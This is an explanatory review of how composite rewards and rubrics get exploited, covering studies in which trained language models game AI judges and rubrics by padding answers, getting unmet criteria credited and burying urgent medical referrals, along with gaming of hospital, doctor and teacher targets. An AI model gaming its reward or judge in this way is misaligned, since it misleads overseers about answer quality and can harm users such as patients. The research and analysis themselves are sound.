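Giving the critical criterion a larger weight could also reverse the incentive to skip it. Attempting it means giving up two easy points for a 40% chance of earning its weight, so the attempt raises the expected score once the weight exceeds 5. If the model succeeded only 10% of the time, the weight would have to exceed 20. To choose a safe weight, a developer would need to know how hard each criterion is for the model and how many easy points it can collect instead, and both change during training.

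### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this kind of reward on medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, using rubrics that mostly had 20 to 30 criteria. An AI judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was a weighted sum of these marks.

They then graded the model in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each question, much like the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising physicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

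Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, a smaller change than the 1.1-point increase from a paraphrase with the same meaning. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3.

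Next, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but sorted each rubric into two to five groups, giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. If a group has four criteria and the model meets three of them half the time each, independently, then meeting the fourth earns the group's credit only one time in eight. Meeting a single easy criterion therefore gains little. A fuller version, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause, so an answer that delays urgent care, for instance, loses the credit for that group.

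The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
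| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Tripling the weights of the criteria the researchers had tagged as critical, about 14% of the total, didn't help either. If all the criteria started with equal weights, tripling would have raised the critical share of the positive weight to roughly 38%, which still left most of the reward for the other criteria.

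ProRubric did about as well without a strict gate, when it gave partial credit for each group. So did a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single score. The researchers observe that none of these versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding up separate criteria than for making them all-or-nothing.

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. Two AI judges that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed about the model trained with ProRubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's answers to the untrained model's in 67%, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the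 untrained model's in 80%.

Compensation is also only part of the explanation. Adding one criterion to the weighted sum, that the answer should stay on the question and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2, almost as high as grouping did. Results also varied by subject. With a different set of four general criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

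All these scores come from AI judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded both measures, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It did worse on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. GPT-5.6 Luna gave much lower scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### Fooling the judge or exploiting the rubric

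If a model's rubric score rises while its answers get worse, the judge may be crediting criteria that the answers don't meet, or it may be grading every criterion correctly with a rubric that gives too little weight to what went wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by regrading the same answers with stronger judges.

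The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference judges. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three reference judges rejected.

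With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore removed much but not all of this exploitation.

The stronger judge didn't solve the problem with the rubric. In the medical run that used it, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 1-to-7 scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

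The weights help explain the split. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added roughly 13 points to the rubric score. It lowered the share of correctness and omission criteria met from 51.6% to 49.6%. If the trained model had failed all of the correctness and omission criteria, it would have lost only about 4 points, and its score would still have risen by about 9.

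Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important failures, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames the weighted sum. Both can be right, because a weighted sum lets gains on other criteria outweigh a penalty, and no formula can penalize a failure that the rubric omits. The evidence on causes is limited, since Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and their reference judges may share errors with the training judges.

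Both kinds of exploitation probably occurred in the first medical experiment too. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet. After training on the weighted sum, it passed between 44% and 46%.

### Does more weight protect a component?

Giving a component more weight doesn't guarantee a better result on it, even when the score involves no judge that the model could fool. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Their reward combined 38 automatic measures in three groups: syntax (whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation), readability, and how well the diagram matches a reference diagram.

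The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.926 on syntax when the three groups had equal weights, but only 0.662 when syntax had 60% of the weight and the other two had 20% each. Emphasizing readability also lowered the readability score, from 0.934 to 0.813.

This seems to be a case of poor optimization rather than overoptimization, although it looks like an optimizer exploiting the weights. Under the syntax-heavy formula, the model trained with equal weights would have earned 0.86 on its valid diagrams, while the model trained on that formula earned 0.68. Training had failed to find a policy that scored well by its own reward.

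The effect of the weights is also uncertain. The same change barely affected syntax in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters (0.888 to 0.881). Llama's score fell sharply to 0.664 with equal weights when the researchers skipped an earlier stage of training on example diagrams. Two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward gave 0.869 and 0.926. The study is a good reason to check the effect of changing weights, but weak evidence that unequal weights are harmful in general.

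Rombach and colleagues also tested a gate that gave any diagram failing a validity check a fixed score, either −1 or 0, whatever its other qualities. The choice between the two scores made no significant difference for Llama. For Qwen, replacing −1 with 0 lowered syntax from 0.888 to 0.750 and raised readability from 0.923 to 0.964. Qwen began producing nearly the same simple structure for every description. Its average over the three groups fell from 0.79 to 0.75, so the gain in readability doesn't seem to have made up for the losses here either.

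### The case against gates and minima

Gates can leave a model with little to learn from. In the medical experiment, training compared eight answers to each prompt and reinforced the better ones, so the model learned nothing about quality from a prompt when all eight answers earned the same reward. If a model passes a gate 1% of the time, all eight answers fail 92% of the time. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers had identical rewards. Appropriateness was about the same as with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Using the minimum component as the score causes a milder version of this problem, because improving any other component earns no reward.

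People disagree about where to put a threshold. The OECD notes that critics often call thresholds in composite indices arbitrary and object that they discard information about how far a result is from the cut-off. A pass/fail threshold gives developers no reason to keep improving a system on a component that it narrowly passes.

Measurement noise also makes the cut-off less reliable. Suppose a developer requires a model to pass 95% of 200 safety tests, and the model's true pass rate is 94%. It will reach the cut-off by luck about a third of the time. If the developer tries five equally good versions, each on a fresh set of tests, the chance that at least one reaches the cut-off is about 87%.

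The most serious objection to the gate is that it increases the reward for fooling the judge of the critical criterion. In the worked example, suppose an answer meets all four easy criteria and skips the critical one, but fools the judge into crediting it. This raises the score from 4/7 to 1 under the weighted sum and from 0 to 1 under the gate, so the gain is more than twice as large under the gate. The gate also gives a good answer a score of 0 if the judge mistakenly decides that it fails the critical criterion.

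Grouped criteria may also be especially prone to judging errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three reference judges rejected. In the most common type, 32.9% of cases, the criterion required two things and the answer did only one. Grouping criteria so that all must hold creates more requirements of this kind.

Requiring several judges to pass an answer helps only if they don't make the same errors. In one study, the stronger judge wrongly gave credit about one seventh as often as the weaker one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

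## Does adding a metric remove a flaw or redirect the optimization?

When a score leaves out something important, the obvious fix is to add a metric for it. In the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion recovered almost a third of the lost appropriateness. But a new metric covers only the gap someone noticed, and the optimizer may then exploit another.

### What happens to the things a score omits

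*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a proxy that is accurate but incomplete. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each one. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system maximizes it.

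Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy further by reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase a measured one, much as an employee paid for some tasks neglects the others.

This isn't always harmful, because the gains on the measured attributes may outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives a condition under which they don't. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u is closed and bounded. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimization pushes utility down to u or below, however low u is. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this situation,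 since each further gain on a measured attribute is worth less relative to the losses it causes elsewhere. The result applies even if the proxy omits only one attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, the proxy is the sum of the first two, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, utility rises until all four attributes equal 5, for a total of 20. If the system continues, revenue and engagement quality reach 7.1 each, the other two fall to 0, and utility drops to 14.1.

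The table shows the final utility as the designer adds attributes to the proxy. The last column covers a case where attributes can fall to −30 and each point below zero frees 10 units of the 100-unit budget.

| Attributes in the proxy | Lowest possible value 0 | Lowest possible value −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | −58.4 |
| Revenue, engagement quality | 14.1 | −22.6 |
| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity | 17.3 | 4.6 |
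| All four | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Each added attribute helps in this example. If no attribute can go below zero, three metrics are enough to improve on the starting utility of 16. If well-being can fall to −30, the same three metrics leave people much worse off than no optimization would. Adding a metric protects the attribute it measures, but the damage that is still possible depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall.

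Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding the omitted attributes constant. In the example, this prevents any loss but also any gain, because the starting values already use the whole budget. They also consider changing the proxy as conditions change, and they prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state under assumptions that include diminishing returns. In each round, the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of resources, and the system holds everything else fixed. In the example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue until both equal 5, and the second could do the same with well-being and engagement quality. Utility then reaches 20, although the proxy never contains more than two attributes. This method requires people to know which attributes matter most at each point, and a system that can leave all the others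 alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that such a system is hard to build.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

The theorem assumes that the system's metrics contain no errors, but reward models do contain errors, which developers often try to correct one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting a bias toward long answers makes other problems worse.

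They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, by reinforcement learning against an open reward model. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each answer's reward, so the reward combined two metrics, the reward model's score and the answer's length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Average result | No penalty | Largest penalty |
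|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on free-form trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and length would have considered the correction a success. Sycophancy didn't change significantly either. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

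Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

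### When does another bias grow?

A calculation in the paper's appendix shows what determines the outcome. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality. In the original model's outputs, each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. The KL-penalized solution then shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by the penalty weight β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes

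- average confidence by −ρ(length, confidence)/β;
- average quality by −ρ(length, quality)/β,

where ρ is the correlation in the original model's outputs. If longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5) and better (ρ = 0.5), then with β = 1 the correction raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5, the same pattern as in the experiment. If longer answers tend to be more confident, removing the length bias reduces overconfidence too.

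Lamparth and colleagues count any increase or decrease in another unwanted feature as "substitution" if quality doesn't improve. This is broader than the word's usual meaning. For instance, the second bias shrinks in their mathematical example of harmful substitution.

These formulas also explain why a benchmark of fixed answers can miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues construct four models that a developer might train, and keep the benchmark answers, the reward model and the correction the same for all of them. The correction raises quality for two of the models and lowers it for the other two. In each pair, it changes the other bias for only one model. Every benchmark score is identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer.

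The solution is to compare the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction. The proof that this comparison is enough follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by average quality and average bias in those outputs. The comparison still requires someone to measure quality and list the biases that matter.

### Published corrections that look better than they are

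Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n. One, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between reward and length and subtracts it. On a set of open-ended instructions, with all prompts pooled, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

Best-of-n, however, compares answers to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than the original one. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. Accuracy on those problems fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. Length-adjusted win rates on the open-ended instructions fell in two cases and rose in two others. The researchers didn't track other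 biases in this test, so the losses could come from substitution or from overcorrecting for length.

The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, still improved results with four of the five reward models. Three researchers worked on both that paper and this study.

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the retest. Twelve others measured a gain in the optimized policy's outputs but did not track a stated set of other biases. This missing evidence does not show that all these corrections failed.

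Length can also be linked to other biases, such as sycophancy. Across 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the poster were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic replies, although sycophancy didn't rise significantly in the training experiment.

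Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short training run on at least two different starting models. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They should also report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty weight, so a correction that shrinks the rewards may look safer only because it weakens optimization.

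### Stopping each score before it does harm

A developer can limit how far training pushes a metric instead of correcting the metric. *The Perfect Blend* notes that a single stopping point for all reward models is impractical because each may have different flaws. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate limit for each component of a composite reward.

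"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply, and the intent score measures whether the reply has the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity to stand in for the quality they wanted. When they trained on either score alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the score's value at that peak its proxy point.

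Moskovitz and colleagues then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. Its highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found separately. Suppose one metric rewards added examples, the other rewards added caveats, and answers improve until they are 40 words longer. Either metric alone can safely add 40 words, but together they should add only 20 each, because stopping each at its separate limit would add 80. The researchers attribute the difference in their experiment to correlation between the scores, though they did not test this by varying the correlation.

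Their most successful method keeps the policy close to the original model while requiring each score to reach its limit. It maximizes

−(KL divergence) + Σ ξᵢ(scoreᵢ − limitᵢ),

and adjusts the weights ξᵢ during training. A weight rises while its score is below the limit and falls once the score exceeds it. It can become negative, so further increases are penalized.

This method gave better results than ordinary training with fixed weights, as did a version that only required each score to reach at least its limit. Both the fixed weights and the limits came from ten preliminary runs, so the search effort was comparable. The method remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Limits 10% too low made quality level off sooner, while limits 10% too high allowed overoptimization. Limits found for both scores together worked better than limits found for each score separately.

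Capping both scores while maximizing their sum worked less well, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also tested an automatic search that adjusts the limits within a single training run. It performed well with much less computing, but sometimes settled on limits that were only locally optimal.

All these methods need some information about target quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality measure to set the limits and to judge the results, so their experiment couldn't reveal flaws in that measure. The experiment also involved only two components and a small model. Finding a joint limit for ten metrics would be harder, because a developer would need to know how quality depends on combinations of all ten.

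Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that such limits keep the policy unnecessarily close to the original model. A limit on the score can't distinguish a better answer from one that exploits the reward model. Their alternative penalizes tokens that the reward model's training data doesn't support. In their tests, the reward model's preferences matched the gold evaluator's on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. They report better results than their baselines, including the constrained method. But they used a single reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how well separate limits work for a composite reward. Their method also wouldn't remove a bias that the training data supports.

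### When does an added metric leave less room to cheat?

One argument for more metrics is that a single score treats very different outputs as equal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same reward. A second metric may distinguish them. If an output must pass every metric, adding one can shrink the set of passing outputs but not enlarge it. A weighted sum lacks this guarantee because a new component can raise the score of an output that previously scored poorly.

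An added metric can reject most of the bad outputs and still raise the proportion of bad ones among those that pass. Suppose 50 good answers and 50 bad ones pass the existing checks. A new length limit rejects 40 of the bad answers but also 45 of the good ones. That leaves 10 bad answers and 5 good ones, so the proportion of bad answers rises from half to two thirds. An added check improves the mix only if good answers pass it at a higher rate than bad ones, and the developer has to measure both rates on the kind of outputs that optimization produces.

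Removing one flaw doesn't automatically redirect optimization pressure to another, although the opposing argument holds that it must. In the calculation with length, confidence and quality, if the three features are uncorrelated and β stays fixed, removing length from the reward leaves the other two unchanged. In support of the opposing argument, Wang and colleagues warn that when developers keep updating an evaluator and a policy against each other, the two may settle on shared blind spots.

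The result is different if training continues until it reaches a fixed KL divergence. The policy can then change confidence and quality more, because it no longer uses part of that divergence to change length. In the same uncorrelated case, both move √(3/2) times as far from their starting averages, or about 22% further. The correction improves the answers and increases overconfidence, so both arguments are partly right.

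An added metric is most likely to help when it measures something the optimizer was sacrificing, and when the qualities still unmeasured don't compete for the same resources or can't get much worse. It is more likely to shift the problem when correcting one feature makes another flaw easier to exploit, or when developers respond to the correction by optimizing harder. Measuring more features of the trained policy's outputs can help distinguish these cases, but as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

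## What happened when human institutions rewarded several indicators at once?

Employers and governments have long paid people for the parts of a job they can measure. Because people may then neglect the other parts, the usual remedy is to measure more of them. Economists have a standard model of when this remedy works, and several large public schemes have tested it on hospitals, doctors and teachers.

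### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) to do several tasks, some hard to measure. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the cost of that effort depends on all the tasks together. Pay is linear, meaning a fixed wage plus a set amount for each point on each measure. The worker adds effort to a task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it.

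One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Let a be effort spent on basic skills, which the tests measure, and b effort spent on reasoning, which they don't. Suppose the teacher's cost is

(a² + b² + ab)/2.

The marginal costs are then a + b/2 and b + a/2, so work on either task makes the other more tiring. Suppose professional pride is worth 0.5 to the teacher for each unit of effort on either task. Setting both marginal costs equal to 0.5 gives a = b = 0.33. The school then adds a bonus that raises the reward for basic skills to 1. Solving a + b/2 = 1 and b + a/2 = 0.5 gives a = 1 and b = 0. The teacher's total effort has risen by 50%, but the teacher has stopped teaching reasoning.

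A bonus for teaching basic skills can still raise the total value of teaching. Each extra unit of basic skills reduces reasoning by half a unit, so if the two are equally valuable, their total value rises from 0.67 to 1. If a unit of reasoning is worth twice as much as a unit of basic skills, the total is 1 before and after, and the extra effort adds nothing. If one kind of teaching is useless without the other, the bonus reduces the total value to zero.

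Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the measured task when nobody can measure the other:

(V₁ − V₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms are second derivatives of the cost, σ² is the noise in the measure, and r is the worker's dislike of risk. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, so the bonus is (V₁ − V₂/2)/(1 + 0.75rσ²). The numerator subtracts what the employer loses on the unmeasured task. The denominator reduces the bonus because a noisy measure makes the worker's pay risky.

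When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger. If the cost includes −ab instead of +ab, the same bonus raises both efforts, from 1 each to 1.67 and 1.33.

When a job combines a task that can be measured with one that can't, flat pay is best if the unmeasured task is essential and the two compete for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time but can't easily measure attention to detail. If the contractor cares only about how much effort he makes in total, and not how it is divided, any bonus for punctuality will lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, and the owner will get a worthless job. A fixed wage avoids this, provided the contractor will do some work without a bonus. The result holds even for a contractor who doesn't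 mind risk.

In the model, using several indicators can also help. If the school could measure reasoning as well and raised both rewards to 1, the teacher would put an effort of 0.67 into each task, twice the original amount. The school could also divide the work, giving one teacher the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another teacher the rest.

None of the evaluations below compared a long list of indicators with a short one, so we have to infer the effect of using several indicators from what happened to the things each scheme rewarded and the things it left out.

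### Hospital targets in England

From 2001, the English National Health Service (NHS) published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each of its organizations, called trusts. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, with emphasis on a few, mostly about waiting times. Managers of low-rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror". They compared England's results before and after the regime began, and with those of the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings.

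| Target | Reported result | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments should deal with patients within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target |
| Ambulances should reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | The worst trusts went from about 40% to nearly 70% | Inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of trusts |
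| Nobody should wait more than 12 months for a planned admission | By March 2003 almost nobody in England did, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts |
| New eye patients should get a prompt first appointment | One large hospital met the target | The hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years |

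Some of the improvement was probably real. The comparison with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland makes a general trend an unlikely explanation, and the National Audit Office found that shorter emergency stays had made patients more satisfied. In surveys, the share of patients reporting stays of less than four hours rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. This also supports the claim of progress, but the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so the records greatly overstated the progress.

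Ambulance trusts even had some control over how success was defined, because they decided which calls were life-threatening. The proportion they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some of what Bevan and Hood count as gaming also helped patients temporarily, as when hospitals brought in extra staff for the measurement period. Hospitals also gamed the measure by cancelling operations during that period, which disrupted other patients' care.

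Using about 50 kinds of targets mostly shifted the harm from gaming to care that didn't count toward a hospital's own rating. The eye hospital met a target for new patients at the expense of existing ones, whom no target covered. Holding patients in ambulances protected the hospital's rating but kept crews from answering other calls. Ambulance response times had a target, but it counted toward a different trust's rating. Few of the targets measured the quality of treatment, and a separate study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

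Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much of it was offset by worse care in areas that weren't measured. Nobody had systematically audited the data, and much of it came from the organizations being assessed. The studies they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of organizations, but those studies were scattered inquiries into particular targets, so they don't give an overall rate. Bevan and Hood would keep targets, but audit the data, make some details of the assessment unpredictable and send inspectors in person.

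### Paying family doctors for 150 indicators

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which began across the UK in April 2004, rewarded family doctors for a much broader range of work. It started with more than 150 indicators and provided 20–25% of a practice's income. Practices earned points on each indicator, and the NHS converted the points into money. *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply of health care?* puts the maximum for clinical care at 550 points, or about £41,250 for an average practice in the first year.

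Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. For 11 of these, they could compare performance with what earlier trends predicted. Care was already improving before the payments began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give the scheme too much credit.

The table gives the median difference from the predicted level, in percentage points. The indicators differ between columns, so the rows show patterns rather than how a fixed set of indicators changed over time.

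| Kind of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewarded indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Complex tasks, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 | – |

After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. The method may explain part of this decline. Some indicators were already close to 100%, so projecting a rising trend could predict more improvement than was possible. Ho and colleagues excluded cases where the prediction exceeded 100%, but predictions just below that limit would also make the scheme look less effective than it was.

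Unrewarded care declined only slightly, by 1.9 points across 19 indicators in a single study. Simple tasks such as taking a measurement fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed (−0.2). This fits the multitask model, in which paid work draws effort from unpaid work. Surveys also found that patients were slightly less likely to see the same doctor each time. But in some studies, doctors extended a rewarded activity, such as advice on quitting smoking, to groups of patients for whom they received no payment. Here the paid and unpaid work seem to have been complements, probably because a practice that sets up a routine for some patients can easily use it for others.

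The long list didn't stop doctors from gaming individual indicators. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of year, and they clustered at the payment target. Meeting a threshold on paper takes less work than controlling a patient's blood pressure, however many thresholds there are.

The evidence from ending payments looks stronger, because recorded quality had been stable beforehand. One study in the review, *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023), used England as a comparison when Scotland dropped the scheme in 2016. But recorded quality may have fallen because doctors provided less of the care or because they stopped writing it down. Under the rules, an unrecorded blood pressure counted as uncontrolled, so worse record-keeping alone would have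 lowered the score.

Health outcomes are harder to fake but also harder to attribute to one scheme. Good primary care can prevent some hospital admissions, and by the QOF's third year, such admissions for the conditions it covered had fallen 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions. Other policies also aimed to reduce these admissions, so the payments may not account for the whole fall. Deaths from the covered conditions did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with similar countries.

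Together, the results suggest that broad coverage limited the harm to other care but produced little lasting improvement. There may be workable options between 150 narrow indicators and none. In Tower Hamlets, a borough of London, 29 of 36 practices left the QOF, with no financial penalty, for a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report a small but statistically significant reduction in the QOF data. That is a modest loss if the new scheme improved things the QOF didn't measure, but we can't tell from QOF data whether it did.

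### Rating teachers on several measures

American school reformers hoped that combining measures would produce fairer ratings of teachers than test scores alone. The Gates Foundation's Measures of Effective Teaching project collected several measures of the same teachers. *Combining Multiple Performance Measures* simulated different ways of combining these measures, using the project's estimates of how reliable they were and how closely they agreed. Such simulations can show how much measurement error affects a composite, but not how people behave once their jobs depend on it.

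A second Gates Foundation project tested that on a large scale. From 2009, three school districts and four networks of charter schools (publicly funded but independently managed) rated teachers on classroom observations and their students' progress. They used the combined rating in decisions about pay, training, tenure and dismissal. *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) evaluated the project over six years by comparing its schools with similar ones elsewhere. A later summary by the same team, *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (2019), put total spending at $597 million.

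The schools built working evaluation systems, and most teachers considered the measures valid. But ratings rose every few years until most sites classed just 1–2% of teachers as ineffective. Before these reforms, according to *Combining Multiple Performance Measures*, districts with a simple pass/fail rating had passed more than 99% of teachers. The new systems divided the rest into more levels, but after years of work the share of teachers rated lowest had changed little. Similarly, *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (Kraft and Gilmour, 2017) found that the vast majority of 24 states with reformed evaluation systems still rated very few teachers unsatisfactory.

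Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that observation ratings rose because observers became more generous, rather than because teachers improved. An independent measure of teaching also showed little sign of improvement. Principals have to keep working with the teachers they rate, and a low rating could lead to a teacher losing tenure or a job. Adding observations to test scores therefore added a component that was easier to inflate. Many teachers also taught subjects or grades without standardized tests. Some sites gave these teachers their school's average score, which is a weak measure of an individual's teaching.

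The ratings also affected where teachers were willing to work. The evaluation, as quoted by the education news site Chalkbeat, found that teachers in Hillsborough County, Florida, were reluctant to move to schools with greater needs, despite the district's offer of extra money and support, because they expected to earn lower scores there.

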